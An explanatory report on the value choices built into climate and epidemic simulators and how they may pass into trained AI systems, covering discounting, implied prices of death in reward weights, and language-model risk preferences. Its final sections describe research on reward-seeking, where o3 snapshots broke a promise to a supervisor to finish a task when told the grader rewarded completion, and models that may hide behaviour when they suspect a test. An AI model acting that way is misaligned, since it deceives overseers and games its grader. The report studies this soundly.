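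With η = 3, each tenfold fall in consumption makes the loss of wellbeing about 100 times as large. If each such fall is only ten times less likely than the one before, it adds ten times as much to the expected loss, and the total has no limit. The total is finite if each fall is a thousand times less likely. In Weitzman's own model, the tail is so fat that a guaranteed extra dollar in the future becomes infinitely valuable at any η above zero, a result he calls the "dismal theorem". He roughly guessed that doubling greenhouse gases has a 5% chance of eventually causing more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of causing more than 20°C, but called these numbers "wildly uncertain".

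Putting a floor under consumption removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on the floor. Weitzman derives one from what a society would pay to reduce its risk of destruction. With η = 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption if survival is valued at 100 times yearly consumption, and 0.1% if it is valued at 1,000 times. An extra dollar at the floor then counts for roughly 10,000 times as much as a dollar today in the first case, and 1,000,000 times as much in the second.

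Nordhaus (2010) replies in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the theorem needs both a very fat tail and a utility function with no lower limit. Such a function would have the world spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a hit. He also argues that the temperature tail ends at about 12°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide. He bases this limit on an Antarctic ice core, which shows carbon dioxide and temperature rising and falling together over 400,000 years. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, that correlation overstates how strongly the gas warms the planet, and so gives an upper limit. Finally, he examines falls in output across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and concludes that their tail would be fat enough for the theorem to apply only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than normally observed.

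The asteroid example is a good reason to reject an infinite loss, but it doesn't show which finite loss to use. The other two points are weaker, because a cap of 12°C doesn't limit the damage, as Weitzman had already pointed out, and national disasters since 1950 are a poor guide to warming that no society has experienced. The threshold of 4 is also less reassuring with Epstein-Zin preferences that set risk aversion at investors' levels of 5 to 10.

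Nordhaus also points out that even an enormous catastrophe affects the choice of action only if some available action changes its odds.

No simulator returns an infinite loss, because something in the code prevents it, such as a cap on damages, a clipped reward, or a small constant added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With log utility (η = 1) and today's consumption set to 1, total collapse lowers wellbeing by 4.6 units if the constant is 0.01 and by 18.4 units if it is 0.00000001. With η = 2, the loss is about a million times larger with the smaller constant. An auditor should list the constant among the value choices, since it may be the only thing in the simulator that determines how bad the end of civilisation is.

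### Training on a single best guess

Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. If a simulator fixes sensitivity at 3°C, the AI never encounters a higher value in training, so any risk aversion about the climate in the reward formula has no effect on what it learns.

For example, suppose that 3°C of warming costs 3% of consumption and 6°C costs half of it. (Weitzman later proposed a damage function with about that loss at 6°C.) With a 90% chance of 3°C and a 10% chance of 6°C, the average loss is 7.7%. A planner with log utility would give up 9.2% of consumption to avoid the warming, and one with a risk aversion of 5 would give up 21%. If they were trained only on the most likely case, 3°C, both would give up 3%.

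*AI4GCC* (2023), a critique of the RICE-N climate negotiation simulator, objects that 5°C of warming costs only about 5% of GDP under the DICE damage function, and that the simulation has no doomsday scenario. It suggests a large negative reward for passing a certain temperature. But if the simulator's climate sensitivity is fixed, agents could learn exactly where the threshold lies and stop just short of it. They have a reason to keep a safety margin only if the sensitivity varies between runs and they can't observe it. The size of the penalty then determines how wide a margin is worth keeping.

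Drawing the sensitivity at random helps only if bad draws come up often enough in training. A disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance per run has a 37% chance of never occurring in 1,000 runs. Developers can simulate such disasters more often than they would really happen and give them less weight in the average to compensate, but a clipped reward would still understate how bad they are.

Averaging value choices before running a model can also distort the result. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (Dong, Tol and Wang, 2025) used survey data to estimate ρ and η for 79,273 people in 76 countries and calculated the social cost of carbon separately for each person. The average of those costs was about six times the cost calculated from the average ρ and η, because very patient people's values produce extremely high costs and nobody's values produce a cost below zero in the model.

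### When nobody knows the odds

Economists call a gamble with known odds a risk, and one with unknown odds ambiguity. A coin toss is a risk. Whether a given amount of warming will trigger an ice-sheet collapse is closer to ambiguity, because we can't determine the odds from the historical record. Many people dislike ambiguity more than risk, and in a field experiment at the 2015 Paris climate conference, policymakers generally did too.

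In Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen's model, the planner acts on a pessimistic version of the odds. In their case with frequent disasters, the planner behaves as if disasters were 30% more common and destroyed 2.1% of consumption instead of 1.6%. They argue that this pessimism is plausible because someone with a century of data would still mistake one set of odds for the other about 32% of the time. At an η of 0.67, the pessimism raises the carbon cost from $98 to $163 in this case, and from $107 to $181 in the case with rarer, larger disasters.

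These increases are much larger than the effect of risk aversion, but they mostly reflect how much pessimism the researchers assumed. Disasters that are 30% more common and about a third larger do roughly 70% more expected damage, and the cost rises by nearly the same proportion. Lemoine and Traeger, who placed the ambiguity in the climate system instead of in the damages, found only a marginal effect. Weitzman doubts that a separate aversion to ambiguity is needed, since ordinary expected utility already responds strongly once it includes uncertainty about the odds.

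Other methods don't use probabilities. Max-min picks the action with the best worst case. Min-max regret picks the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best alternative is smallest. Suppose leaving interest rates alone gives a loss of 17 in each of two models of the economy, while raising them gives a loss of 13 in one and 20 in the other. Max-min leaves rates alone, because a loss of 17 is better than a loss of 20. Min-max regret raises them, because raising them is at most 3 worse than leaving them alone, while leaving them alone could be 4 worse than raising them. Cai thinks max-min is often too conservative. Guerriero and colleagues add that it can lead to paralysis when several catastrophes are conceivable and it is unclear which should take priority.

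Standard training treats ambiguity, where the odds are unknown, as risk, where they are known, because calculating expected reward requires definite probabilities. These probabilities may appear in the code only as a sampling schedule. For example, a developer who uses each of three damage functions in a third of the runs has in effect given each a one-in-three chance of being correct.

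## Epidemic models: the price put on illness, death and restriction

An epidemic simulator might predict that another week of lockdown would prevent some deaths and close some businesses. To turn that prediction into a single reward, someone has to decide how many deaths are as bad as a week of lockdown. Developers rarely state this trade-off, but an auditor can often calculate it from the weights in the reward.

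### From reward weights to the price of a death

In *Optimising Lockdown Policies for Epidemic Control using Reinforcement Learning*, Khadilkar, Ganu and Seetharam (2020) trained a network to decide each week which of India's 640 districts to lock down. At the end of a simulated year, each district's reward subtracts penalties for its deaths, infections and days of lockdown. Their summary equates a week of lockdown in an average district with 0.1 deaths per million people, or with 0.2 infections per million.

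They don't put lockdown in money terms, so an auditor has to assume a figure. India produced roughly $2,000 per person in 2019, or about $40 million a week per million people. If a lockdown halves that, then

$$\text{price of a death}=\frac{\text{output lost per million people}}{\text{deaths per million with the same penalty}}=\frac{\$20\text{ million}}{0.1}=\$200\text{ million}$$

The 0.1 is rounded. In the full formula, the penalty for a day of lockdown is 1/364, and the penalty for deaths is 250,000 times the share of the population that dies. A week of lockdown therefore carries the same penalty as 0.077 deaths per million people, which raises the price to $260 million.

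| Assumed loss from a week of lockdown, per million people | Price of a death, using 0.1 | Price of a death, using 0.077 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10 million | $13 million |
| $5 million | $50 million | $65 million |
| $20 million | $200 million | $260 million |
| $40 million (all output stops) | $400 million | $520 million |

US regulators value a prevented death at a little over $10 million. The reward would match that only if a week of lockdown cost about $1 per person. Lockdowns also do harm that economic output doesn't measure, such as lost schooling, so the implied price of a prevented death is probably higher than the one in the table.

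The study's weights are extreme, because in the units of the original formula they equate a year of lockdown with four deaths per million people. They look fairly balanced in a review by Liu, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Empowering Epidemic Response*, which lists them as 1.0 for lockdown, 1.0 for infections and 2.5 for deaths.

The infection penalty further raises the dollar value placed on preventing a death. The penalty for one infection is 40% of the penalty for a death, although only 1.6% of infections in the simulated disease are fatal. If the reward counts every infection during the run, each death comes with about 62 infections, whose combined penalty equals that of 25 deaths. Preventing a typical death along with those infections is then worth about $5 billion.

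Training uses the average of the end-of-run reward and a weekly reward. As printed, the weekly formula divides the lockdown penalty by the district's population, but the end-of-run formula doesn't. This discrepancy is worth checking in the code, because if training used the printed version, half of the training signal barely penalized lockdown.

Khadilkar and colleagues trained the network on a price of roughly $200 million per life, but this isn't their opinion of what a life is worth. They note that the costs are "fully tunable" and warn against using their results out of context to design public policy. The trained policy locked down early and widely, and in simulation it produced both fewer deaths and fewer lockdowns than two simple threshold rules, so it does better than them at any price. The price would matter in a comparison with a looser policy that allowed a few more deaths but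 much less lockdown, but they report results for only one set of cost weights.

### Statistical lives and healthy years

The regulators' figure is a value of a statistical life (VSL), which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate these amounts from surveys or from the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs.

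Richer people can afford to pay more to reduce their risk of death, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises with income. A simulator that used local values would penalise a death in a rich region more than one in a poor region. Economists who used local values for the IPCC's 1995 report drew protests. A single worldwide value avoids this inequality, but it could lead a poor country to spend more on reducing small risks than its people would choose, leaving less for food or schools.

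People also disagree about whether the value of a statistical life (VSL) should depend on age. Regulators usually apply the same VSL at every age, so preventing a 90-year-old's death counts as much as preventing a child's. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency dropped an alternative calculation that valued people over 70 at 37% less, after protests against what critics called the "senior death discount".

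The other common measures count years of life. Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) are years lived multiplied by a health score, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is a year of healthy life lost to early death or to living with illness. Health programmes try to gain QALYs and avert DALYs.

Both measures favour saving younger people, who usually have more years left. Supporters argue that someone who dies at 30 has missed out on more than someone who dies at 80. Critics answer that the remaining years may matter just as much to an old person. The original DALY also gave extra weight to years in young adulthood, but its users later dropped that weighting.

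Disability causes a sharper dispute. If a lasting disability has a health score of 0.5, saving a disabled person's life gains half as many QALYs as saving a non-disabled person of the same age. Disability advocates call this discrimination, and they point out that the scores often come from the public, who tend to rate life with a disability as worse than disabled people do. But without health scores, a treatment that let someone walk again without extending their life would be counted as having no benefit. DALYs partly avoid the problem because they count the same number of years lost to a death whatever the person's health was.

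Neither measure depends directly on income, but income affects the price put on a healthy year, since governments often base that price on what their country can afford.

The choice between counting lives saved and counting healthy years saved can easily change which policy scores best. Suppose plan A saves 100 people aged 80, who each have 8 healthy years left, and plan B saves 30 people aged 30, who each have 50 left. Plan A saves more lives, but plan B saves 1,500 healthy years compared with plan A's 800.

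| What the score counts | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 100 | 30 | A |
| QALYs gained | 800 | 1,500 | B |
| QALYs, if the people in plan B have a disability scored at 0.5 | 800 | 750 | A |
| VSL of $3 million in A and $12 million in B, where incomes are four times higher | $300 million | $360 million | B |

Few epidemic rewards use any of these measures. Liu and colleagues compare six designs that balance lives against livelihoods, and only one, by Nguyen and Prokopenko, counts DALYs. Its reward is the health benefit minus the cost of social distancing, with each averted DALY valued at $10,000, $50,000 or $100,000. Suppose a restriction costs $500 million and averts 20,000 DALYs. That is $25,000 per DALY, so the restriction is worthwhile at the two higher values but not at $10,000. By comparison, if each death means the loss of 15 healthy years, the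 $200 million per death implied by the Indian lockdown weights comes to about $13 million per healthy year.

### Deaths and restrictions in other rewards

The other designs in the review measure health by infections, hospital patients or deaths. For livelihoods, they use stand-ins such as days of lockdown, retail sales, or the gap between how much people want to travel and how much they are allowed to. Each stand-in leaves something out. For example, a reward based on retail sales barely changes when a school closes. Liu and colleagues also warn that combining everything into one weighted sum can hide other reasonable balances between health and the economy, especially if the weights are badly chosen.

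#### Deaths as lost output

In *Optimization of Infectious Disease Intervention Measures Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the RICE-N group) trained an AI on a simulation of the UK's first Covid wave. Deaths lower its reward twice, because the health part penalises new infections, severe cases and deaths, and the economic part subtracts the lost output of everyone who is infected, quarantined or dead.

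Counting a death both directly and as lost work can be reasonable, since a death also causes grief. But the lost work stops counting when the simulation ends. If the economic term covers everyone who has died so far, a death on day 10 of the 133-day run removes 123 days of output, while a death on day 130 removes only 3. The formula also assumes that everyone produces the same amount, including children and pensioners. Using actual earnings would be more economically realistic, but the lost-work term would then add almost nothing to the penalty when a retired person dies.

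The health reward also adds one point for every recovery, so, ignoring discounting, each person who catches the disease and recovers changes it by one point minus the infection penalty. If that penalty is below one, the health reward rises when more people catch a mild case. Zhang and colleagues don't print the weights, so an auditor has to get them from the published code to check this or to calculate how heavily a death counts.

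The trained policy limited infections to about 300,000, compared with 2.9 million in a simulation of the UK's actual response, and cut the economic loss from 37% to 10%. Those percentages come from the reward's economic formula, which uses coefficients the paper doesn't print, so they shouldn't be read as GDP forecasts.

#### Letting users set the weights

*On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses one of four levels of restriction for England every ten days and lets users change the reward. The reward deducts one point a day for each occupied intensive-care bed. It also includes a penalty for restrictions, which rises the stricter they are and the longer they last. For each day of full lockdown, the penalty is 800 points multiplied by the number of days the lockdown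 has lasted so far and by a weight that the user sets.

| User's weight on restrictions | Cost of day 1 of full lockdown, in intensive-care bed-days | Cost of day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 160 | 4,800 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 12,000 |
| 0.8 | 640 | 19,200 |

With the higher weights, the trained policies avoided strict measures even when this meant more patients in intensive care. It is reasonable for the penalty for strict measures to rise over time, because people run out of savings and tire of restrictions. But a health minister who moved the weight from 0.2 to 0.8 would probably not realise that, by day 30, one more day of lockdown would count as much as 19,200 bed-days. Users need a table like this one as well as access to the weight.

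This reward doesn't include deaths. A care-home resident who dies without reaching intensive care adds no penalty, nor does someone who survives a long illness at home. To work out the implied penalty for a death, an auditor would need outside data on the number of bed-days per death, and the result would still cover only deaths in intensive care.

The paper also gives two versions of the penalty for running out of beds. One is 100,000 points for each day above 6,000 beds, and the other is 1,000,000 points for each day above 5,000. At a weight of 0.8, full lockdown would have to run continuously for about five months before a day of it scored worse than a day of overflow under the smaller penalty, and for more than four years under the larger one.

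#### Keeping the costs apart

*EpidemiOptim* (Colas, Rouillon and colleagues, 2020), an older toolbox tested on a model of the Paris region, counts deaths and lost GDP separately. Users can weight the two, set a maximum for either, or look at a range of trade-offs. Lost GDP is measured in euros, so the price put on a death is easy to work out once any rescaling is undone. A user who treats 1,000 deaths as equal to €3 billion of lost GDP has priced a death at €3 million. The GDP figure already includes output lost to illness and death, so the full penalty for a worker's death is a little higher.

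Setting a maximum number of deaths implies a very different trade-off. If the limit is 10,000 and deaths are not otherwise penalized, the first 10,000 carry no penalty, and no economic gain can justify one more.

The price a model puts on a death is also different from the cost of preventing one. Colas and colleagues cite estimates that France's first lockdown cut GDP by at least 10.1% and prevented about 690,000 deaths. If the 10.1% refers to a full year's output, the lockdown cost roughly €350,000 per death prevented. Whether that was worth paying depends on the price put on a death.

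#### Weights taken from past policy

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, by the AI Economist team, trains one policy for the US federal government and others for the 50 states and Washington, D.C. Each government's score is

$$F=\alpha H+(1-\alpha)E$$

where H is a health index based on deaths, E is an economic index, and α is the priority given to health. The researchers set each α to the value that maximises welfare under the restrictions that the government actually imposed. This makes it easier to compare the AI's decisions with real ones, but it treats past policy as evidence of what each state valued. A governor who wanted stricter rules but lacked the legal power to impose them could look indifferent to deaths. (A later section covers how to infer values from decisions more generally.)

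The same α can also imply a lower price per death in a state where restrictions save more people. In every state, H runs from 0 under the loosest restrictions to 1 under the strictest, and E runs from 1 to 0. Suppose the strictest restrictions would cost each of two states $50 billion but prevent 10,000 deaths in one and 50,000 in the other. With α = 0.5, preventing a death is worth about $5 million on average in the first state and $1 million in the second.

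Small changes in α can have very large effects. In the simulation, quadrupling the federal government's ratio of health to economic priority raised its average subsidies from $35 billion to $4.4 trillion. The US government actually paid out about $630 billion. The simulated subsidies soften the economic damage from restrictions and so encourage states to impose more of them.

| Work | Health outcomes counted | Cost of restrictions | What an auditor needs to find the price of a death |
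|---|---|---|---|
| Khadilkar and colleagues | Infections, deaths | Days of lockdown | Output lost per day |
| Zhang and colleagues (UK) | Recoveries, infections, severe cases, deaths | Lost output, testing, quarantine, lockdown | Weights and scaling from the code |
| Iannucci and colleagues | Intensive-care beds | Rises with strictness and length | Output lost per day, bed-days per death |
| Colas and colleagues | Deaths | Lost GDP | The user's weights |
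| *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* | Deaths | Lost output | α and the range of both indexes |

### EpiWorld and the rules around it

In EpiWorld, a system by Memon and colleagues, a language model tests its proposed measures on a learned epidemic model. The main score is total hospitalisations over eight weeks, with no penalty for restrictions. For the US Omicron wave of early 2022, the system's measures cut predicted hospitalisations by 59% compared with what states actually did, from 406 per 100,000 people to about 165. The reductions were 22% in simulated Covid outbreaks and 33% in simulated flu outbreaks.

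The paper's other headline figure, an average reduction of about 16%, has a different baseline. It compares six language models with and without a skill library, which includes lessons stored from earlier simulations. The reductions ranged from 1% for GPT-5 to 30% for GPT-4o.

The 59% figure comes from the same learned model that the system used to improve its decisions, so some of the gain could come from exploiting that model's errors. For simulated Covid, the researchers reran the measures in the separate simulator that had generated the data, and the reduction grew from 22% to 26%. That is reassuring, but they couldn't run the same check for the real wave.

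Fewer hospitalisations usually mean less serious illness, but a short hospital stay can count as much in the score as a fatal one. The score leaves out deaths at home, lost wages, missed school and loneliness. A measure that prevents even one hospitalisation therefore improves the score, however disruptive it is.

In a test on simulated Covid, EpiWorld cut hospitalisations by 39%, while a fixed rule with about the same average level of restriction cut them by 21%, so most of the difference came from better timing and targeting rather than from closing more things. But the average doesn't show who bears the restrictions. One stored lesson, drawn from California and New York, is to move from moderate to strict measures in dense urban areas with high social vulnerability, because moderate measures work less well there. That may be sound epidemiology, but it places heavier restrictions on people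 who may be least able to cope with them, and doing so doesn't lower the score.

Fixed protocol rules are meant to keep the proposals reasonable by limiting how strict measures can be at each stage of an epidemic, requiring legal authority for a lockdown, and setting a 14-day minimum for stepping measures down. Across 2,640 decisions on real US data, the strictest measures allowed were hand hygiene in 42% of cases, mild measures in 21% and closures in 37%. The rules never allowed a full stay-at-home order. This is a stronger value choice than most weights because it applied no matter how many hospitalisations such an order might have prevented.

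In practice, 41% of the proposals went beyond these limits. Almost all of them kept masks and testing in place as a wave declined. Memon and colleagues accept this because the burden is small, a judgement about restrictions that is not part of the score. They class the other 2% as unsafe and refer them to a person for approval.

Another rule sets the order in which groups receive vaccines, following official US and World Health Organization guidance. In the US Covid campaign, health workers and care-home residents came first, followed by people over 75 and front-line essential workers. Under a strict order, no benefit to a later group can justify moving a dose from an earlier one. Someone who wanted to save the most years of life, or to slow transmission fastest, might choose a different order. Modellers can involve the public in that choice, as a later section describes. EpiWorld's rules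 also forbid allocating vaccines by price or insurance, and require a person to review plans with an equity score below 0.8.

The vaccine order can't have affected any of the published results, because none of the tests let the AI divide vaccines between groups. The flu tests let it choose only the overall level of vaccination. An auditor who looked only at the results would therefore miss this rule, which would start to matter once a developer let the AI decide who gets vaccinated first.

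## Whether the simulator's value choices become the model's own

Correcting a reward formula does not change a system that has already trained on the old one. Whether that system retains the old value choice depends on which of the three senses of "de facto values" the auditor means, and on whether the system is a small network trained only on the simulator or a language model that started with preferences from earlier training.

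### A small network, inside and outside its simulator

A network like the AI Economist's tax planner learns only from the simulator. If training works well, the network chooses the actions that score highest, so inside the simulator its implied values match the score more or less by construction. The score here is the reward the network received in training, after any clipping and with the discount factor included. If training works badly, its values don't match the score, as happened with Wolf's agents that learned to do nothing.

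Even a perfect match between a network's actions and the simulator's score doesn't identify the weights in that score, because many scores share the same best action. In the earlier interest-rate example, raising the rate scores better than doing nothing for any output weight below 7/3, so a network would learn to raise it just as well under a weight of 2 as under a weight of 1.

The network's choices are weaker evidence about values in deployment, where the dynamics differ. Suppose that in another economy the same rate rise pushes output to 3% below potential instead of 2%. The rise now beats doing nothing only if the weight on output is below 7/8. If a network trained with a weight of 1 kept making the rise, its choices would seem to imply a weight below 7/8, although nothing inside it had changed. The AI Economist's planner may be a real case of this, because a planner that has learned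 a fixed tax schedule will set the same rates in any economy.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case in which a video game agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. Anyone who had watched only the training levels would have concluded that the agent was trying to get the coin.

### Setting a language model's risk aversion

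A language model is trained on a great deal of text about money, risk and future generations before any simulator scores it. Whether later training can replace its default preferences is therefore an empirical question. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) provides the cleanest test so far.

They had models choose between two portfolios by answering with a single letter. The prompt gave only each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary. Before a language model outputs a word, it computes a number called a logit for every possible next word, and a word's probability rises exponentially with its logit. The gap between the logits for "A" and "B" therefore shows how strongly the model leans towards one portfolio. Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is identical to a standard economic model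 of choice, in which people pick the option with the highest utility plus some random noise. They then fitted the gaps to a simple utility function:

$$\text{logit}_A-\text{logit}_B=k\left[(\mu_A-\mu_B)-\beta(R_A-R_B)\right],\qquad R=\sigma^2+\mu^2$$

Here μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percentage points. Risk aversion is β, and k measures how sharply the model's choices respond to differences in utility.

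For example, a safer portfolio might return 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and a riskier one 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. Their R values are 136 and 1,369, so the safer portfolio is better if β is above 6/1,233, or about 0.0049.

Models often favour an option because of its position in the list, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders to cancel the bias. They read the logits of seven open-weight models directly. They used repeated choices to estimate the risk aversion of five proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

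All twelve models were risk averse, with β ranging nearly fourfold, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). On the example pair, the β estimates imply that Qwen and GPT-4o mini (0.004) prefer the riskier portfolio, while Ministral and GPT-4o (0.007) prefer the safer one. An auditor also needs k, which measures how consistently a model follows its preference. Llama 3.1 (8B) has the second-highest β, 0.0091, but the lowest k, so it would pick the safer portfolio only about 55% of the time.

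Buchanan and Foster then tried to change Llama's risk aversion. They fine-tuned it, which means they adjusted its weights with further training, until its logit gaps matched the gaps that the formula gives for a β of their choosing. They tested the results on pairs of portfolios that the model had not seen in training:

| Target β | Recovered β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (almost indifferent to risk) | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
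| 0.0045 | 0.00456 | 0.000017 |

The paper states that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but both fall outside the intervals calculated from its standard errors. The misses are still tiny compared with the distance the model moved.

So training can install a chosen value in a language model, at least for this task. It is less clear that a simulator's reward would do the same, because the researchers gave the model the exact odds to aim for on every pair, while a reward only scores the action the model takes. On the example pair, the safer portfolio is best for every β above 0.0049, so plain reward training would push towards the same choice for all of them. To teach the difference between 0.004 and 0.0045, a simulator would have to include decisions where those two values lead to different best choices.

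Many training methods for language models also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. If λ is the strength of the usual penalty, the best policy's logit gap is the original gap plus the difference in reward divided by λ. When the reward is the utility function above with a risk aversion of β*, the model ends up with a weighted average of its old value and the new one:

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\frac{k_0\beta_0+\beta^{*}/\lambda}{k_0+1/\lambda}$$

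where k₀ and β₀ describe the model before training. With a β* of 0.0001 and λ = 1, Llama 3.1 (8B) would go from 0.0091 to about 0.0004, almost all the way. Gemma 4 (31B), which has the highest k, would go from 0.0045 only to 0.0027. By this reckoning, the model that Buchanan and Foster chose to fine-tune was the easiest of the twelve to change.

Their test also used the same kind of question as the training, in the same wording, and wording has a large effect on β. When the researchers put the question to the original Llama in a more compact layout, its β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, about as far as fine-tuning moved it. Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. Letting models reason step by step before answering lowered β for Llama and Ministral and raised it for Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 (8B). The rewording tests cover the seven original open-weight models but not the two fine-tuned ones, so the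 installed values might not carry over to a different layout, let alone a different subject.

### Spread to other tasks

There is some evidence that narrow training can also change what a model does in unrelated tasks, the broadest sense of "de facto values".

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, fine-tuned some copies of GPT-4o to always choose the riskier option in multiple-choice economic decisions, and others to always choose the safer one. The training examples never mentioned risk-seeking, yet the models could afterwards describe their attitude to risk correctly. The training had therefore changed something more general than a habit of picking certain answers. But a model's description of itself doesn't establish how it would act in other tasks, such as giving pension advice.

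Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, changed a model's attitude to risk without training it. They had Gemma 2 (9B) make 3,000 choices between gambles, found the pattern of internal activity associated with the gambles it favoured, and then added or subtracted that pattern while the model ran. This changed both its choices between gambles and how dangerous it rated real-world acts such as cheating on an exam. The model may therefore use some of the same internal processes for both tasks, in which case training on one narrow task could also affect others. However, the researchers chose the best layer to intervene on separately for each task (layer 39 for the gambles and layer 8 for the ratings), which weakens the evidence for shared processes.

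The effects of reinforcement learning can also spread beyond the training tasks. OpenAI reported that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios also improved its results on several alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, including gains in subject areas left out of the training, but got much weaker results on other models. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which rewarding overt cheating made models behave worse on unrelated prompts. In all of this work, the rewarded behaviour was obviously good or bad. The value judgement in a climate model's discount rate is much less obvious, so these results may not carry over to it.

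A less obvious route runs through the text that surrounds a decision. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that reinforcement learning can amplify traits that the reward never targets, and they describe the process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

$$\text{change in how common a trait is}\;\propto\;\operatorname{Cov}(\text{reward},\text{trait})$$

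Suppose half of a model's answers about carbon taxes include a remark that distant harms are speculative. In a simulator that discounts heavily, those answers also tend to propose weaker emissions cuts, so their average reward is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the rest. The covariance between the remark and the reward is 0.05, and the remark becomes more common even though the reward depends only on the tax rate. Dubey and colleagues' design would allow this because it leaves the text around each decision unrewarded. An auditor with the training logs can calculate the covariance for any trait that seems worrying, but the result only describes answers to the training prompts, so it doesn't show whether the remark will also appear in pension advice.

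If something spreads to the model, it may not be the value choice the developer wrote down. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a formal model of how agents learn trade-offs, represents training by how often each action gets rewarded in each situation, so two scores that reward the same actions equally often have the same effect on the learner, whatever the reasons behind them. A developer can, for example, lower ρ and raise η without changing the discount rate, so that future people count for less because they will be richer rather than because they come later. A model trained only on emissions cuts would get nearly the same rewards either way, so there is little reason to expect it to become impatient rather than averse to inequality.

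### Models that follow the grader

A model can also behave exactly as its simulator rewards without adopting any of the simulator's values. It may have learned to work out what its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) rewards, and then do it. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. As long as the grader stays the same, a reward-seeker can behave identically to a model that has absorbed the grader's values.

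To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They took snapshots from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training, and trained copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented memos, articles and similar documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. This conflict matters because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may infer that its users want the same thing, and go along with it to be helpful.

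Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on its reading of the grader's preferences. During training, the grader's influence also grew over trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, but conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, had much the same outcome throughout.

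This is good evidence that reward-seeking can develop, but it comes from one training run, o3's, and mostly short coding tasks, so it doesn't show that all reinforcement learning has this effect. On some tasks the growth was small or uncertain. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect with the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find it. That negative result is hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a failure to find reward-seeking may only mean the set-up was poor.

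*Physics of RL*, which uses a toy mathematical model, suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. This seems plausible for simulators. With one simulator and a fixed score, a simple habit scores as well as reasoning about the score does, but with six simulators whose weights keep changing, working out what each one rewards starts to help. A developer who varied the value choices between runs, hoping to avoid instilling any of them, might therefore end up with a reward-seeker. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so developers could check for this.

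### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose a language model has trained on a climate simulator with the DICE-2016 discounting values, and someone asks it whether to spend $30,000 now to prevent $1 million of damage in a century. Those values make the damage worth $12,000 today, so the simulator would reward a no. Stern's values make it worth $122,000, so a simulator that used them would reward a yes. Assume that the model would have said yes before this training. What it does next depends on what it learned:

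| Test | If it absorbed the discount rate | If it follows the grader | If it learned a habit tied to the simulator's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns that the simulator now uses Stern's values | Still no | Yes | Still no |
| The question comes up as ordinary advice, with no grader | No | No firm prediction | Yes |
| It comes up as advice, and a new grader seems to reward patience | No | Yes | Yes |

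The middle cell has no firm prediction because, as Højmark and colleagues argue, a reward-seeker has nothing to guide its behaviour once there is no grader. It might fall back on its old defaults or act as if some grader were present. If the developer changes the discount rate and the model gets no sign of it, none of the three explanations predicts an immediate change in behaviour. With retraining, all three predict an eventual change, though a reward-seeker would probably switch first, as soon as it worked out the new rule.

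Announcing the new rate in the prompt is a poor way to run the first test. A helpful model might switch to Stern's values because it infers that the user prefers them, and a model that suspects it is being tested might hide its usual behaviour. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues print, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. Their method of using invented documents should work better. From these documents, one copy of the model would learn that the simulator rewards patience while the finance ministry using the model wants market rates, and another copy would learn the reverse.

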